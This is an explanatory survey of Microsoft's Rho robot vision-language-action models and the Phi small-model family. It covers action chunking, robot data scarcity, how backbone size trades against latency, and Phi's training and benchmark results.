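# Microsoft's Rho-alpha and Rho robot models and the Phi small-model family they are built on

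## How a robot model follows a spoken or written instruction

Rho-alpha and Rho are models from Microsoft Research that turn an instruction in ordinary language into the movements of a two-armed robot. In January 2026, *Advancing AI for the physical world* introduced Rho-alpha as Microsoft's first robotics model derived from Phi, the company's family of small vision-language models, and Microsoft invited organisations to apply to evaluate it. In September the same project published a technical report, *Rho*, by Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026), and released a family of Rho models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained models. The September report does not use the name Rho-alpha, so readers should not assume that the two are the same model. To plug in a charger, a robot needs sight, some command of language and fine control of its arms. Phi was not built to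 control arms, which raises the questions of how much a compact language model helps a robot and how good the evidence for that is.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a power strip and asked which socket is free, it answers in a sentence. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Developers usually build a VLA from a finished VLM, which becomes its backbone. In one common design, they add a smaller network, the action expert, which turns the backbone's internal representation into movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes both this design and an alternative in which the language model writes out the movements itself, symbol by symbol, as it would a sentence. Rho has a separate action expert.

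### From the instruction to the motors

One instruction in Microsoft's January demonstration was close to "insert the plug into the bottom socket". The task requires bimanual manipulation, which means handling objects with two robot arms. In the version that Bagaria and colleagues tested, one arm steadies a power strip while the other pulls out an adapter, turns it and pushes it into a second strip.

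Speech-recognition software usually converts a spoken instruction into text, which the model then processes like a typed instruction. The model also receives current images from the robot's cameras (often one overlooking the table and one on each wrist) and numbers describing the state of the robot's body, such as its joint angles and how far its grippers are open.

Images and words must be in the same form before one network can process both. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how most recent VLMs do this. A visual encoder cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second, much smaller component, the projector, converts those lists into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes picture patches and words together, so the word "bottom" can affect how the network represents the part of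 the image that shows the lower socket. An ordinary VLM would then write an answer, but a VLA with an action expert doesn't need to produce any text, because the action expert takes the language model's intermediate numbers directly as input.

The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted all at once. Each entry gives a target for both arms, for instance the position and angle of each gripper and how wide it should open. Rho's action expert produces the chunk by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a usable set of movements in small steps. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs in *VLA-HWBench*, and their chunks held between 5 and 50 movements. At 20 movements a second, the rate of the simulator used as a reference in that study, a chunk covers between 0.25 and 2.5 seconds of motion.

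Chunks make motion smoother and reduce the number of calls to the model. They also help the model imitate human operators, for reasons that are only now becoming clear. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) matched the performance of chunking without explicitly using it, both in simulation and on real robots, so chunking may be more a convenience than a necessity.

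A low-level controller, rather than the model, drives the motors. This conventional program, which takes no language input, works out which joint angles would bring each gripper to its target and sends the commands that move the arm there. It may carry out the whole chunk or only the beginning. Then the cameras supply new images, the model runs again on the same instruction, and a new chunk replaces whatever remains of the old one. As Jiang and colleagues explain, using more of each chunk gives smoother motion and requires less computing, but the robot reacts later to changes. If the power strip slides a centimetre just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the arm will keep reaching for the old position until the next chunk arrives.

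Computing time makes this worse, because the model's images are out of date by the time it finishes. Xu and colleagues point out that the robot may also still be carrying out earlier commands while the model computes. Some systems start computing the next chunk while the arm is moving, which removes the pauses but doesn't make the images any more recent.

None of this changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish execution, in which new observations change the next movement, from training, in which recorded experience changes the parameters. In the basic arrangement, a robot that misses the socket ten times in a row runs the same network on the eleventh attempt. The basic loop also has no separate check that the job is done. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes, as the chunk required,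 but leaves the cup on the table. Whether the robot recovers depends on what the model outputs for the images that follow, which depends on what its training data covered.

### Learning from demonstrations

A VLA learns its movements from examples, which are usually made by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the session. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, compares this to puppeteering. In Goldberg's example, a trainer chooses every motion of a robot as it repeatedly folds a towel, and each attempt produces a few minutes of video and a record of every motor's position over time. Some operators use a dedicated device that the robot's arms follow, while others use a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models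 the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, note that the headset gives no sense of touch, which often makes fine control difficult. This is a serious drawback when the task is to insert a plug into a socket.

The network learns from these recordings by imitation, which engineers call behavioural cloning. It receives the images and the instruction from one moment in a recording, and the training procedure adjusts it until its output resembles what the operator did next. A well-known weakness of this method is that the recordings cover only the situations that skilled operators got into. If the robot drifts slightly off course, its cameras capture images unlike any in the recordings, so its next chunk is likely to be worse and the error grows.

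Recordings are also specific to the robot they were made on. Roboticists use the word embodiment for a particular robot with its arms, grippers, cameras and control conventions, all of which can differ between robots. A motion that is easy for one arm may be impossible for another, and moving a camera changes every image. Training on several robots together can improve performance on each, according to Stulp and colleagues, but they found little evidence of VLAs that solve tasks on a new kind of robot without further training. One laboratory's recordings are therefore less useful to another laboratory unless both use the same kind of robot.

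### Why robot data is scarce

The builders of language models collected text and pictures from the web that people had already made for their own purposes. *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes that robotics is different because much of the evidence a robot needs does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator.

Collecting robot data by teleoperation is slow and expensive. Each hour requires a robot, a control rig, a trained operator for the full hour, a staged scene and continuing maintenance, according to *HumanScale* (Ma et al., 2026). Even a low-cost station costs about $20,000. DROID, a well-known public collection, holds 350 hours of recordings, which 50 people took 12 months to gather, an average of seven hours each. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours on the most generous count.

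Goldberg puts the shortage of robot data at 100,000 years. A person would need roughly that long to read and view the material used to train a current VLM, while the largest robot dataset on record in August 2025 held about one year of data. (The 20,000 public hours that Ma and colleagues count come to a little over two years.) The comparison is loose, because a year of reading is not equivalent to a year of arm movements, and nobody has shown that a capable robot would need as much data as a chatbot. But even if the figure is a thousand times too high, robot builders are still far short of the data they need.

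Simulation and video of people can partly substitute for robot recordings. Simulators produce recordings easily and work well for robots that walk or fly. Goldberg considers them unreliable for handling objects, because the outcome depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get slightly wrong. A submillimetre error can make a robot drop a glass of water. Video of people using their hands is far more plentiful than robot recordings, and evidence that it helps has grown since Goldberg wrote. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and an otherwise identical one on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both further on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The model trained first on human video did better on real robots, most clearly with unfamiliar objects. However, both models still needed the robot demonstrations, and both were built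 from a video generator, so the result may not apply to a VLA with a language backbone.

### What a pretrained backbone gives, and what it leaves out

VLAs get round the shortage another way, by starting from a finished VLM. Kim and colleagues argued for this by comparing two kinds of model. Robot models that had learned individual skills or instructions from demonstrations could cope with a new object position or a change of lighting, but they struggled with clutter, unfamiliar objects and instructions they had not met in training. Models trained on web-scale images and text already handled that sort of variety. In the plug example, a VLM will have processed a great many pictures of sockets and sentences containing the word "bottom" before it is trained on robot recordings, so it has less to learn from them.

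Stulp and colleagues report that experiments have repeatedly confirmed the value of web data in a VLA's backbone. A smaller comparison by Kim and colleagues gives more insight into what the backbone contributes. They trained two VLMs on the same robot task. With a single object on the table, the two did about equally well. With several objects, where the robot had to pick out the one named in the instruction, one did much better than the other. This is consistent with the idea that the backbone contributes by connecting words to objects.

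Captioned still images contain almost nothing about how hard to push a plug or what a misaligned pin feels like, and Bagaria and colleagues say that vision-language-action models have to learn physical dynamics from robot data alone. Gao and colleagues make the same point, noting that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it.

Training a backbone on robot movements can easily weaken its inherited ability to follow language. Stulp and colleagues compare this to practising a tennis backhand and then understanding the trainer less well. To counter this, builders can freeze the backbone or block the action expert's training signal from reaching it. They can also mix questions about images into the robot training, a practice known as co-training, so that the model keeps using what it learned from the web.

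### What the size of a model costs

Most of the backbones in VLAs now have between two and four billion parameters, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which is small for language models. The simplest reason to keep them small is that the computer has to hold every parameter in memory while the model runs, and a billion parameters take up about two gigabytes at the usual precision.

Enlarging a model also slows it down. Jiang and colleagues calculated that, for one VLA design, the delay would grow roughly in proportion to size. At about 17 billion parameters, the model no longer fitted on a high-end consumer graphics card. It did fit on the kind of computer that engineers mount inside robots, but it could produce only about two chunks of actions a second, against the ten that Jiang and colleagues regard as acceptable. These are estimates of the best that the hardware allows; a well-tuned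 real system, running the original small design, reached between 73 and 83 per cent of the predicted speed.

Xu and colleagues timed real models of many different designs on two such on-board computers and found that parameter count explained at most 15 per cent of the variation in delay. Two models of between three and four billion parameters differed 53-fold in delay. The slower one generated its movements symbol by symbol, with a full pass through the language model for each, while the faster one produced a whole chunk of movements in a few steps. The two studies are compatible, because enlarging a given design slows it down but the choice of design matters more. A small backbone that produces movements inefficiently can easily be slower than a large one that produces them efficiently.

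A robot's model can run on a computer elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a consumer graphics card connected over WiFi returns a chunk of actions sooner than the robot's on-board computer, and that a nearby data-centre machine is faster still. Larger models also tend to do better at the tasks, so the case for a compact backbone is fairly weak for an arm bolted to a bench beside a server. It is stronger for a robot that moves through areas with unreliable wireless, or one whose camera images must not leave the building.

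## Why robot models came to use small language models, 2023 to 2025

The first model to be called a vision-language-action model, Google DeepMind's RT-2, was far too big for a computer mounted on its robot. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, started from two families of vision-language models, PaLI-X with 55 or 5 billion parameters and PaLM-E with 12 billion, and trained them to write movements as text. Each movement was a string of eight whole numbers that gave the shift and turn of the gripper, how far to open it and whether to stop. The team chose large models for their knowledge, since in their view only a large model can answer questions about a wide range of pictures. The models' size made the robot slow. The 55-billion-parameter version had to run on a bank of Google's AI chips in the cloud, which the robot queried over the network, and it produced one to three movements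 a second. The 5-billion-parameter version produced about five.

A year later OpenVLA had 7 billion parameters and produced about six movements a second on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. Kim and colleagues tested it against RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on recordings from many kinds of robot, and OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher across 29 tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because OpenVLA also learned from more demonstrations (970,000 against 350,000), which were cleaned more carefully, and used a different visual encoder. Kim and colleagues wrote that they lacked the computing power to study the effect of the VLM's size.

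Speed became an explicit reason for choosing a small backbone with π0 ("pi-zero"), a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) chose PaliGemma, which has 3 billion parameters, partly for convenience and partly because a small model suits real-time control. They added an action expert of 300 million parameters. The combined model produced a chunk of 50 movements in 73 milliseconds, again on an RTX 4090.

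*GR00T N1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a still smaller model, built for humanoid robots. The full model has 2.2 billion parameters, of which 1.34 billion belong to its VLM, Eagle-2, and it produced 16 movements in 63.9 milliseconds on an L40, a data-centre card. NVIDIA connected the action expert to the language model's twelfth layer instead of its last, and found that this made the model faster and the robot more successful. A plausible reason is that the last layers specialise in choosing the next word, which isn't needed to control a robot.

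Later in 2025, a team led from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argued for small size as a goal in itself. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) objected that existing VLAs cost too much to train and were hard to use outside well-funded laboratories. Their backbone, SmolVLM2-500M (identified in *SmolVLA-MoE*, 2026), had half a billion parameters. They dropped the upper half of its layers, which roughly halved the computation, and reduced each camera image to 64 patches. They could train the model on one graphics card and run it on an ordinary processor. In their own tests, it performed about as well as VLAs ten times larger.

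The backbone shrank by a factor of 110 in two years. In that time most builders also stopped having their models generate movements one symbol at a time, so smaller size was only one reason the models sped up.

### How much time the robot allows

The usual argument for a small backbone is that it runs faster. Most of the robots in the π0 experiments ran at 50 movements a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each. A model that outputs one movement at a time must take in the images, run the whole backbone and output the movement within that limit. OpenVLA produces six movements a second, so each takes about 167 milliseconds, more than eight times the limit. RT-2 takes 200 milliseconds in its 5-billion-parameter version and between 333 and 1,000 in its large one. Even a 3-billion-parameter backbone is too slow. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine,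 2025) reports that π0 spends 46 milliseconds processing the images and the instruction before it starts to generate any movement.

On a slower robot that makes five movements a second, the model has 200 milliseconds to produce each one, which is enough for OpenVLA. Kim and colleagues inadvertently made the model too slow for such a robot when they stored its parameters at 8 bits each, half the usual precision, to save memory. The extra conversion work slowed it to 1.2 movements a second on their test card, while the robot's controller ran at five, and the success rate fell from 71.3 to 58.1 per cent. At 4 bits, precision was lower still, but the model produced three movements a second and the success rate was 71.9 per cent. Both compressed versions predicted the movements in recorded data about as well as the original, so Kim and colleagues attribute the drop at 8 bits to the delay. With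 80 trials per version, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but this is unusually direct evidence that a slow model can fail at a task whose movements it predicts well.

A model has more time for each call if it outputs movements in chunks. π0 outputs 50 movements per call, and the robot carries out 25 of them before calling the model again, so the time limit rises from 20 milliseconds to 25 × 20 = 500 milliseconds. The call takes 73 milliseconds: 14 for the visual encoder, 32 for the rest of the backbone and 27 for the action expert's ten steps. A model nearly seven times slower could still meet the limit.

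A robot that carries out movements in chunks acts on old pictures. If the arm waits while the model computes, the picture is 73 milliseconds old when the first movement starts and 553 milliseconds old when the twenty-fifth starts. By then, a power strip sliding at ten centimetres a second would have moved more than five centimetres. The robot could call the model after every five movements instead, but five movements last only 100 milliseconds, and a call takes 73. With chunks, the model's speed therefore mostly determines how often the robot can use a new picture.

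Computing the next chunk while the arm is still moving avoids the wait, but the two chunks may not fit together. Black, Galliker and Levine give the example of an arm that has started to pass above an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that would take it below. Switching to the new chunk would jerk the arm violently. Their solution, real-time chunking, keeps the movements the arm will make during the computation unchanged and has the model fill in the rest to follow smoothly from them, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture.

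This method can absorb a delay of at most half a chunk, because the robot must carry out at least as many movements as pass during one computation, and the old chunk must still contain enough to cover the next. For a chunk of 50 movements at 50 a second, the limit is half a second. Black, Galliker and Levine report that a robot using the method could light a match with delays of more than 300 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) objects that the smoothing itself takes computing time, and moves that work into training. With either method, a robot doing fairly slow work near a good computer no longer needs a backbone as small as 3 billion parameters just to keep moving. A fast model is still an advantage for catching a sliding object or reacting to a slip.

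### Other savings, and the feared losses

A small backbone also saves memory: the largest RT-2 needs about 110 gigabytes and SmolVLA's full backbone about one.

Adapting a model to a new task also takes less computing when the model is small, though this advantage has narrowed. Kim and colleagues used eight A100 data-centre cards for 5 to 15 hours to retrain all of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one task. They then tried low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, equal here to 1.4 per cent of the total. This took 10 to 15 hours on one card and worked about as well, with a success rate of 68.2 per cent against 69.7 for full retraining. A laboratory with a single good card could therefore adapt a model of this size in 2024.

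The saving on experiments is probably more important to researchers. OpenVLA's final training run used 64 A100s for 14 days, and few groups can repeat such a run to test whether a different backbone would work better. After a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 did badly without pretraining, Brohan and colleagues decided not to try training the 55-billion-parameter version that way. Small models let a team vary one thing at a time, and most of what is now known about backbones comes from such experiments.

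Despite these savings, one worry is that a small VLM knows less. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, credits large VLMs with planning, reasoning from general knowledge and coping with unfamiliar settings. RT-2 provides some evidence of which abilities a smaller model loses. Brohan and colleagues tested two versions on instructions unlike any in the robot recordings, such as pushing a can onto a picture of a heart, picking a healthy snack or moving an apple to the "vaso verde". The 55-billion-parameter version succeeded in 60 per cent of trials and the 12-billion-parameter version in 40 per cent. Most of the gap came from understanding symbols, where the larger model scored 82 per cent and the smaller one 36. In reasoning, the larger model scored 46 per cent and the smaller one 43. The smaller model was better at arithmetic, which the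 team attributed to its training data.

With ordinary instructions but unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions succeeded 62 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two came from different families and the smaller one had been pretrained on similar robot images. But a comparison of OpenVLA with the larger RT-2-X gave a similar result. In one of its two sets of tests, RT-2-X did better only in the category that relied on concepts from the web. So a small backbone seems to make the robot worse at following some unusual instructions, but there is much less evidence that it makes the robot worse at handling things.

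### Swapping the backbone and keeping the rest

Neither of those comparisons isolates the effect of size, which requires changing the VLM and holding everything else fixed. Brohan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with RT-2. They trained the 5-billion- and 55-billion-parameter versions of PaLI-X on the same mixture of robot and web data, then tested them with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The larger model succeeded 63 per cent of the time and the smaller one 44 per cent. A 5-billion-parameter network of the same design with no pretraining succeeded 9 per cent of the time. Pretraining therefore made a larger difference than an elevenfold increase in size, but size also helped.

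The effect of size has been much harder to find in newer VLMs. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained nine of them, with 1.7 to 31 billion parameters, using the same recipe. Each received the same very small output network, the same robot data and a single camera view. The team left out the joint angles so that the models could not work out their movements from those alone. They tested the results in three simulators, and the four sizes of one VLM family, Qwen3-VL, scored as follows.

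| Size of Qwen3-VL | CALVIN (tasks completed in a row, out of 5) | SimplerEnv (success) | LIBERO-Long (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| 4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| 8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| 30 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Each SimplerEnv figure comes from 96 trials, so gaps of five or ten points could be due to chance. Each LIBERO figure comes from 500 trials, and the smallest model is well ahead on that benchmark. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters on each piece of input, so it is effectively smaller than its parameter count suggests. Across all nine VLMs, the smallest, Kosmos-2, scored best in SimplerEnv and worst in CALVIN.

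A VLM's scores on standard tests of answering questions about images predicted its success in a robot model no more reliably than its size did. Zhang and colleagues found that these scores correlated with robot performance in the CALVIN simulator but had no visible relation to it in the others. They also tried seven courses of extra training in skills that sound useful to a robot, such as pointing at a location or judging distance. After each course, the resulting robot model did slightly worse than one built on the unmodified VLM, or at best about the same.

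The visual encoder was the part of the VLM that mattered most. When Zhang and colleagues kept it frozen during robot training, a 7-billion-parameter model's CALVIN score fell from 4.06 to 2.82, well below the 3.86 of a fully trained 3-billion-parameter model. Freezing the table that turns words into numbers made hardly any difference. To test whether the encoder only needed to adapt to the artificial look of a simulator, they trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM to predict a real robot's movements from photographs, then froze its encoder and built a robot model on it. Success in SimplerEnv was 45.7 per cent when the encoder had been trained in that first stage, but 28.0 per cent when only the language part had, practically the same as with no first stage. The encoder had apparently lacked information about movement that it did not need for describing pictures.

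*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) supports this with a different experiment. It continued pretraining a VLM for robotics, then replaced the VLM's original parameters with the new ones while keeping the action expert, robot data and training budget the same. Success rates rose by 7.6 to 21.4 points with no increase in model size. These gains are larger than most of the differences Zhang and colleagues found between sizes of Qwen3-VL.

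Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares three backbones, PaliGemma2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on real robots and finds no consistent benefit from size. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 managed to fold a shirt, so the team kept it. One task is weak evidence for choosing a backbone, though choosing one this way is fairly typical.

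Much larger backbones may perform better. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached identical action experts to vision-language models of 2, 8, 32 and 552 billion parameters and trained only the action experts. After 100 demonstrations per task, every backbone from 2 to 32 billion succeeded between 43 and 46 per cent of the time in simulated kitchens unlike those in the training data, while the 552-billion one succeeded 55 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the objects or surroundings of familiar tasks, the largest backbone scored 45 per cent and none of the others scored above 31 per cent. One 32-billion model did worse than the 2-billion model from the same family.

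Increasing model size also helped at the lower end of the size range when demonstrations were scarce. On one set of LIBERO tasks with five demonstrations each, the success rates from the smallest model to the largest were 39, 61, 61 and 77 per cent. With 50 demonstrations, they were 86, 89, 95 and 95 per cent. Going from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the range that contains Rho's backbone, therefore added 21 points with five demonstrations and three with 50. Because robot data is usually scarce, this result supports a somewhat larger backbone more strongly than anything in the table above.

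The advantage of the largest VLM, the 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is hard to interpret. The experiment froze every backbone, which Zhang and colleagues found harmful, and small models are the easiest to unfreeze and train properly. DeepSeek also came from a different family and received more than twice as many pieces of input for each observation. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) tested VLMs with no robot training, and success rose steadily from 2 to 27 billion parameters but little from there to 397 billion. DeepSeek's lead may therefore owe as much to how its makers trained it as to its size.

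The delay with larger backbones was tolerable. Yu and colleagues measured 115 milliseconds per action chunk with a 2-billion-parameter backbone, about 142 with a 32-billion one and 216 with the largest, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. The action expert took about 70 milliseconds in every case. These times required data-centre cards, one for each of the smaller models and four for the largest, so they are a poor guide to how large a model a robot could run on its own hardware.

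Yu and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot on picking up a phone charger, passing it from one gripper to the other and plugging it into a power strip. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials with the 552-billion-parameter backbone and four of ten with the 2-billion one. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a gap that wide in about one of 17 such comparisons. A third version used the small backbone of π0.5, the successor to π0, which had already been trained on a large body of robot data. It succeeded in eight of ten trials. When the charger or the strip was in an unfamiliar position, the π0.5 version succeeded in seven of fifteen trials, compared with eight for the 552-billion version and five for the 2-billion one. The samples are too small to rank the π0.5 and 552-billion versions, but the results suggest that robot training can make up for much of a compact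 VLM's disadvantage in size.

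## The Phi family before it was used for robots, 2023 to March 2026

Microsoft's researchers started the Phi family to find out to what extent better training data could make up for a model's small size. Earlier work had shown that language models improve fairly predictably as they get larger or train for longer. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the model small and worked on the data. They argued that much of the code on the web teaches very little, because it depends on files that aren't shown or only sets up buttons and constants, and that a model should learn faster from self-explanatory text like that in a good textbook.

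The team first had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 samples of Python code by their value to a beginner, then trained a simple classifier on those grades to filter a collection of 35 million files. This cut the collection from 35 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A language model tends to write much the same textbook whenever it gets the same request, so the team varied the topics, the intended readers and the names of the functions in the exercises.

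The result, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and took four days to pretrain on eight A100 GPUs. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions from a description, it got 50.6 per cent right at the first attempt. GPT-3.5, which had written part of its training data, scored 47 per cent, and StarCoder, a model 12 times larger trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6. Gunasekar and colleagues also trained a 350-million-parameter model on several datasets to compare them. It peaked at 12.2 per cent with unfiltered code and reached 17.7 with filtered code, in fewer than half as many training steps. Adding the synthetic textbooks brought a smaller gain, to 20.1 per cent.

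*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the method beyond code. Its model, phi-1.5, was the same size as phi-1 and did about as well as models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on nearly all the benchmarks. A variant trained only on filtered web text also beat every existing model of similar size. Phi-2 followed, with 2.7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, it scored 56.7, against 54.8 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and 60.1 for Mistral 7B, according to *Small but Significant* (2025).

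Later Phi models stayed fairly small, but Microsoft used far more data and computing power to train them. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that fits on a phone and scored 69 per cent on MMLU. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times as many as phi-1's whole dataset contained. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that used synthetic data throughout training. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, rates phi-4 as comparable to models of 70 billion parameters and reports that it was trained on 9.8 trillion tokens over 21 days on 1,920 H100 cards. That is about 1,260 times as many card-days as phi-1 needed, on faster cards.

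### The first Phi models that take images

Phi-3-Vision added image input in 2024, and its successor, Phi-3.5-Vision, had 4.2 billion parameters. In Microsoft's *Keynote* on the model, the presenter claimed that it understood images better than larger Microsoft models such as Kosmos and Florence, especially tables, charts and diagrams. In one demonstration, the model used a poor photograph of a coffee-shop menu to work out what a customer would pay. These skills are useful for office software but have little to do with judging a gripper's position relative to a plug.

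Phi-4-multimodal added speech as well. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model shares its 32-layer language model with the text-only Phi-4-Mini. It did badly when Microsoft tested it again a year later, scoring 23.5 per cent on questions about charts and 28.5 per cent on finding items on a screen. The answer format may account for some of these low scores. In the same tests Google's Gemma 3, a capable 12-billion-parameter model, scored 3.5 per cent on finding screen items, which is hard to explain by poor vision alone.

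### Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B

Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is the most important Phi model for Rho because Microsoft distilled Rho's backbone from it. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce what a larger one does. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes how Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B was built from two existing models: SigLIP-2, a visual encoder, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of phi-4 that can write out its reasoning before it answers.

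A projector connects the two parts, as is usual in a VLM. Aneja and colleagues call this mid-fusion, because the model combines pictures and words only after the encoder has processed the pictures. In the alternative, early fusion, a single network processes raw image patches and words together from the first layer. Early fusion can tie words more closely to parts of the picture, but the team chose mid-fusion because it takes far less data and computing. A language model normally lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. According to the model card, Microsoft's *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026), the team changed this so that all the parts of an image can draw on each other, which is meant to help with spatial reasoning.

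Training had three stages. The first trained only the projector, on 1.4 billion tokens of captioned images, and making this stage longer did not help. The second trained the whole model on 188.5 billion tokens of questions and answers about single images. The third used 12 billion tokens of long documents, sets of several images and examples of requests to refuse. Training took four days on 240 B200 GPUs.

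Aneja and colleagues compare their 200 billion tokens of image-and-text data with the more than one trillion used for rivals such as Qwen3-VL. This part of the training did use less data. But they count only 400 billion "unique" tokens for the underlying phi-4, which processed 9.8 trillion tokens in training, so their count understates how much training the whole model took.

#### Image resolution

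An earlier Microsoft study had found that VLMs often fail because they miss a detail in the image, even when their reasoning is sound. Aneja and colleagues therefore trained a 5-billion-parameter version of the model on 10 million image-text pairs, mostly of computer screens, and compared five ways of feeding it images. The best encoder for detailed images was NaFlex, a variant of SigLIP-2 that keeps an image's proportions and uses more tokens for larger images.

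Raising the limit from 2,048 to 3,600 tokens, enough for a 720p picture, increased the score from 9.2 to 17.5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small items on crowded screens. Cutting the image into fixed squares scored 5.4. The higher limit also raised the score on V*Bench, another high-resolution test, from 51.3 to 56.0, but scores on ordinary screens and on mathematics fell slightly. The computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of their number, so the higher limit roughly triples it.

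Rho loses most of this advantage because Bagaria and colleagues shrink each camera view to 256 by 256 pixels, which gives 256 tokens, the fewest the encoder allows. The result on resolution is therefore better evidence of what Rho may be missing than of what it inherited.

#### Data

Most of the training data came from public datasets, which the team cleaned up. Someone spent five to ten minutes reviewing samples from each dataset. If the questions were good but the answers were wrong, the team used GPT-4o and o4-mini to write new ones. Bad questions mostly couldn't be fixed, but a good image could still be used to create a new caption. The team also made "what's changed?" questions from successive screenshots, partly for use in robots, which have to follow a scene as it changes.

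A second set of experiments with the 5-billion-parameter version tested whether training in one skill harms another. Adding 400,000 examples of locating items on screens raised the score on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test than ScreenSpot-Pro, from 48.2 to 60.0 and left mathematics performance unchanged. Aneja and colleagues also report that tripling the mathematics data, by repeating the same 150,000 records, improved both skills, but their results support this only weakly. The screen score rose by 3.1 points and the MathVista score by 1.6 with the larger set of screen data, but with the smaller set the screen score barely changed and the MathVista score fell by 1.4.

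About a fifth of the examples in the final training mix include written-out reasoning, mainly in mathematics and science. The rest give direct answers, and the model learns from the mix when to reason and when to answer directly. It doesn't always use the better mode. Forcing it to reason raised its score on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 44.9 to 53.1, but lowered its score on science diagrams from 84.8 to 79.7. None of this applies directly to Rho, whose backbone writes no text while the robot moves.

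#### Results against a smaller rival

The table shows some of the scores Aneja and colleagues measured, in per cent. The last two models had the same limit on answer length.

| Test | Phi-4-multimodal | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 68.6 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 23.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics with pictures (MathVista) | 50.5 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
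| Resisting illusions and false premises (HallusionBench) | 56.0 | 64.4 | 73.5 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 62.6 | 76.0 | 89.2 |
| Finding items on a screen (ScreenSpot-V2) | 28.5 | 88.2 | 91.5 |

Phi began as a demonstration that a small model could keep up with large ones, but by 2026 Qwen3-VL-8B, with about half as many parameters, did better than the Phi model on eight of the ten tests in the full comparison. Aneja and colleagues emphasize their model's speed, reporting that it is competitive with models that need ten times the computing time and tokens. Any speed gained by writing shorter answers does not help a robot.

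### Good at tests, worse in use?

A persistent complaint about Phi is that its models do better on benchmarks than in open use. The suspicion is understandable, because the exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1 involve completing a Python function from its description, which is also the task in HumanEval. Training on those exercises raised phi-1's HumanEval score from 29 to about 51 per cent. Gunasekar and colleagues checked the exercises for problems resembling HumanEval's and also graded the model in other ways. Phi-1 scored 55.5 per cent on MBPP, a separate set of basic Python problems, so it had not just memorised HumanEval. But both tests consist of short, tidy problems, and a model can be good at those and still do poorly on messy ones.

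Aneja and colleagues tried to address this problem in their own data. Some public datasets had questions so elaborately worded that a model would probably learn to answer only perfectly structured ones, so the team rewrote the prompts in a variety of human styles. It is hard to tell how well this worked. Of the tests Microsoft lists in the model card, the closest to open use is WildVision, a benchmark of 500 questions that real users submitted, but the card gives no score for it.

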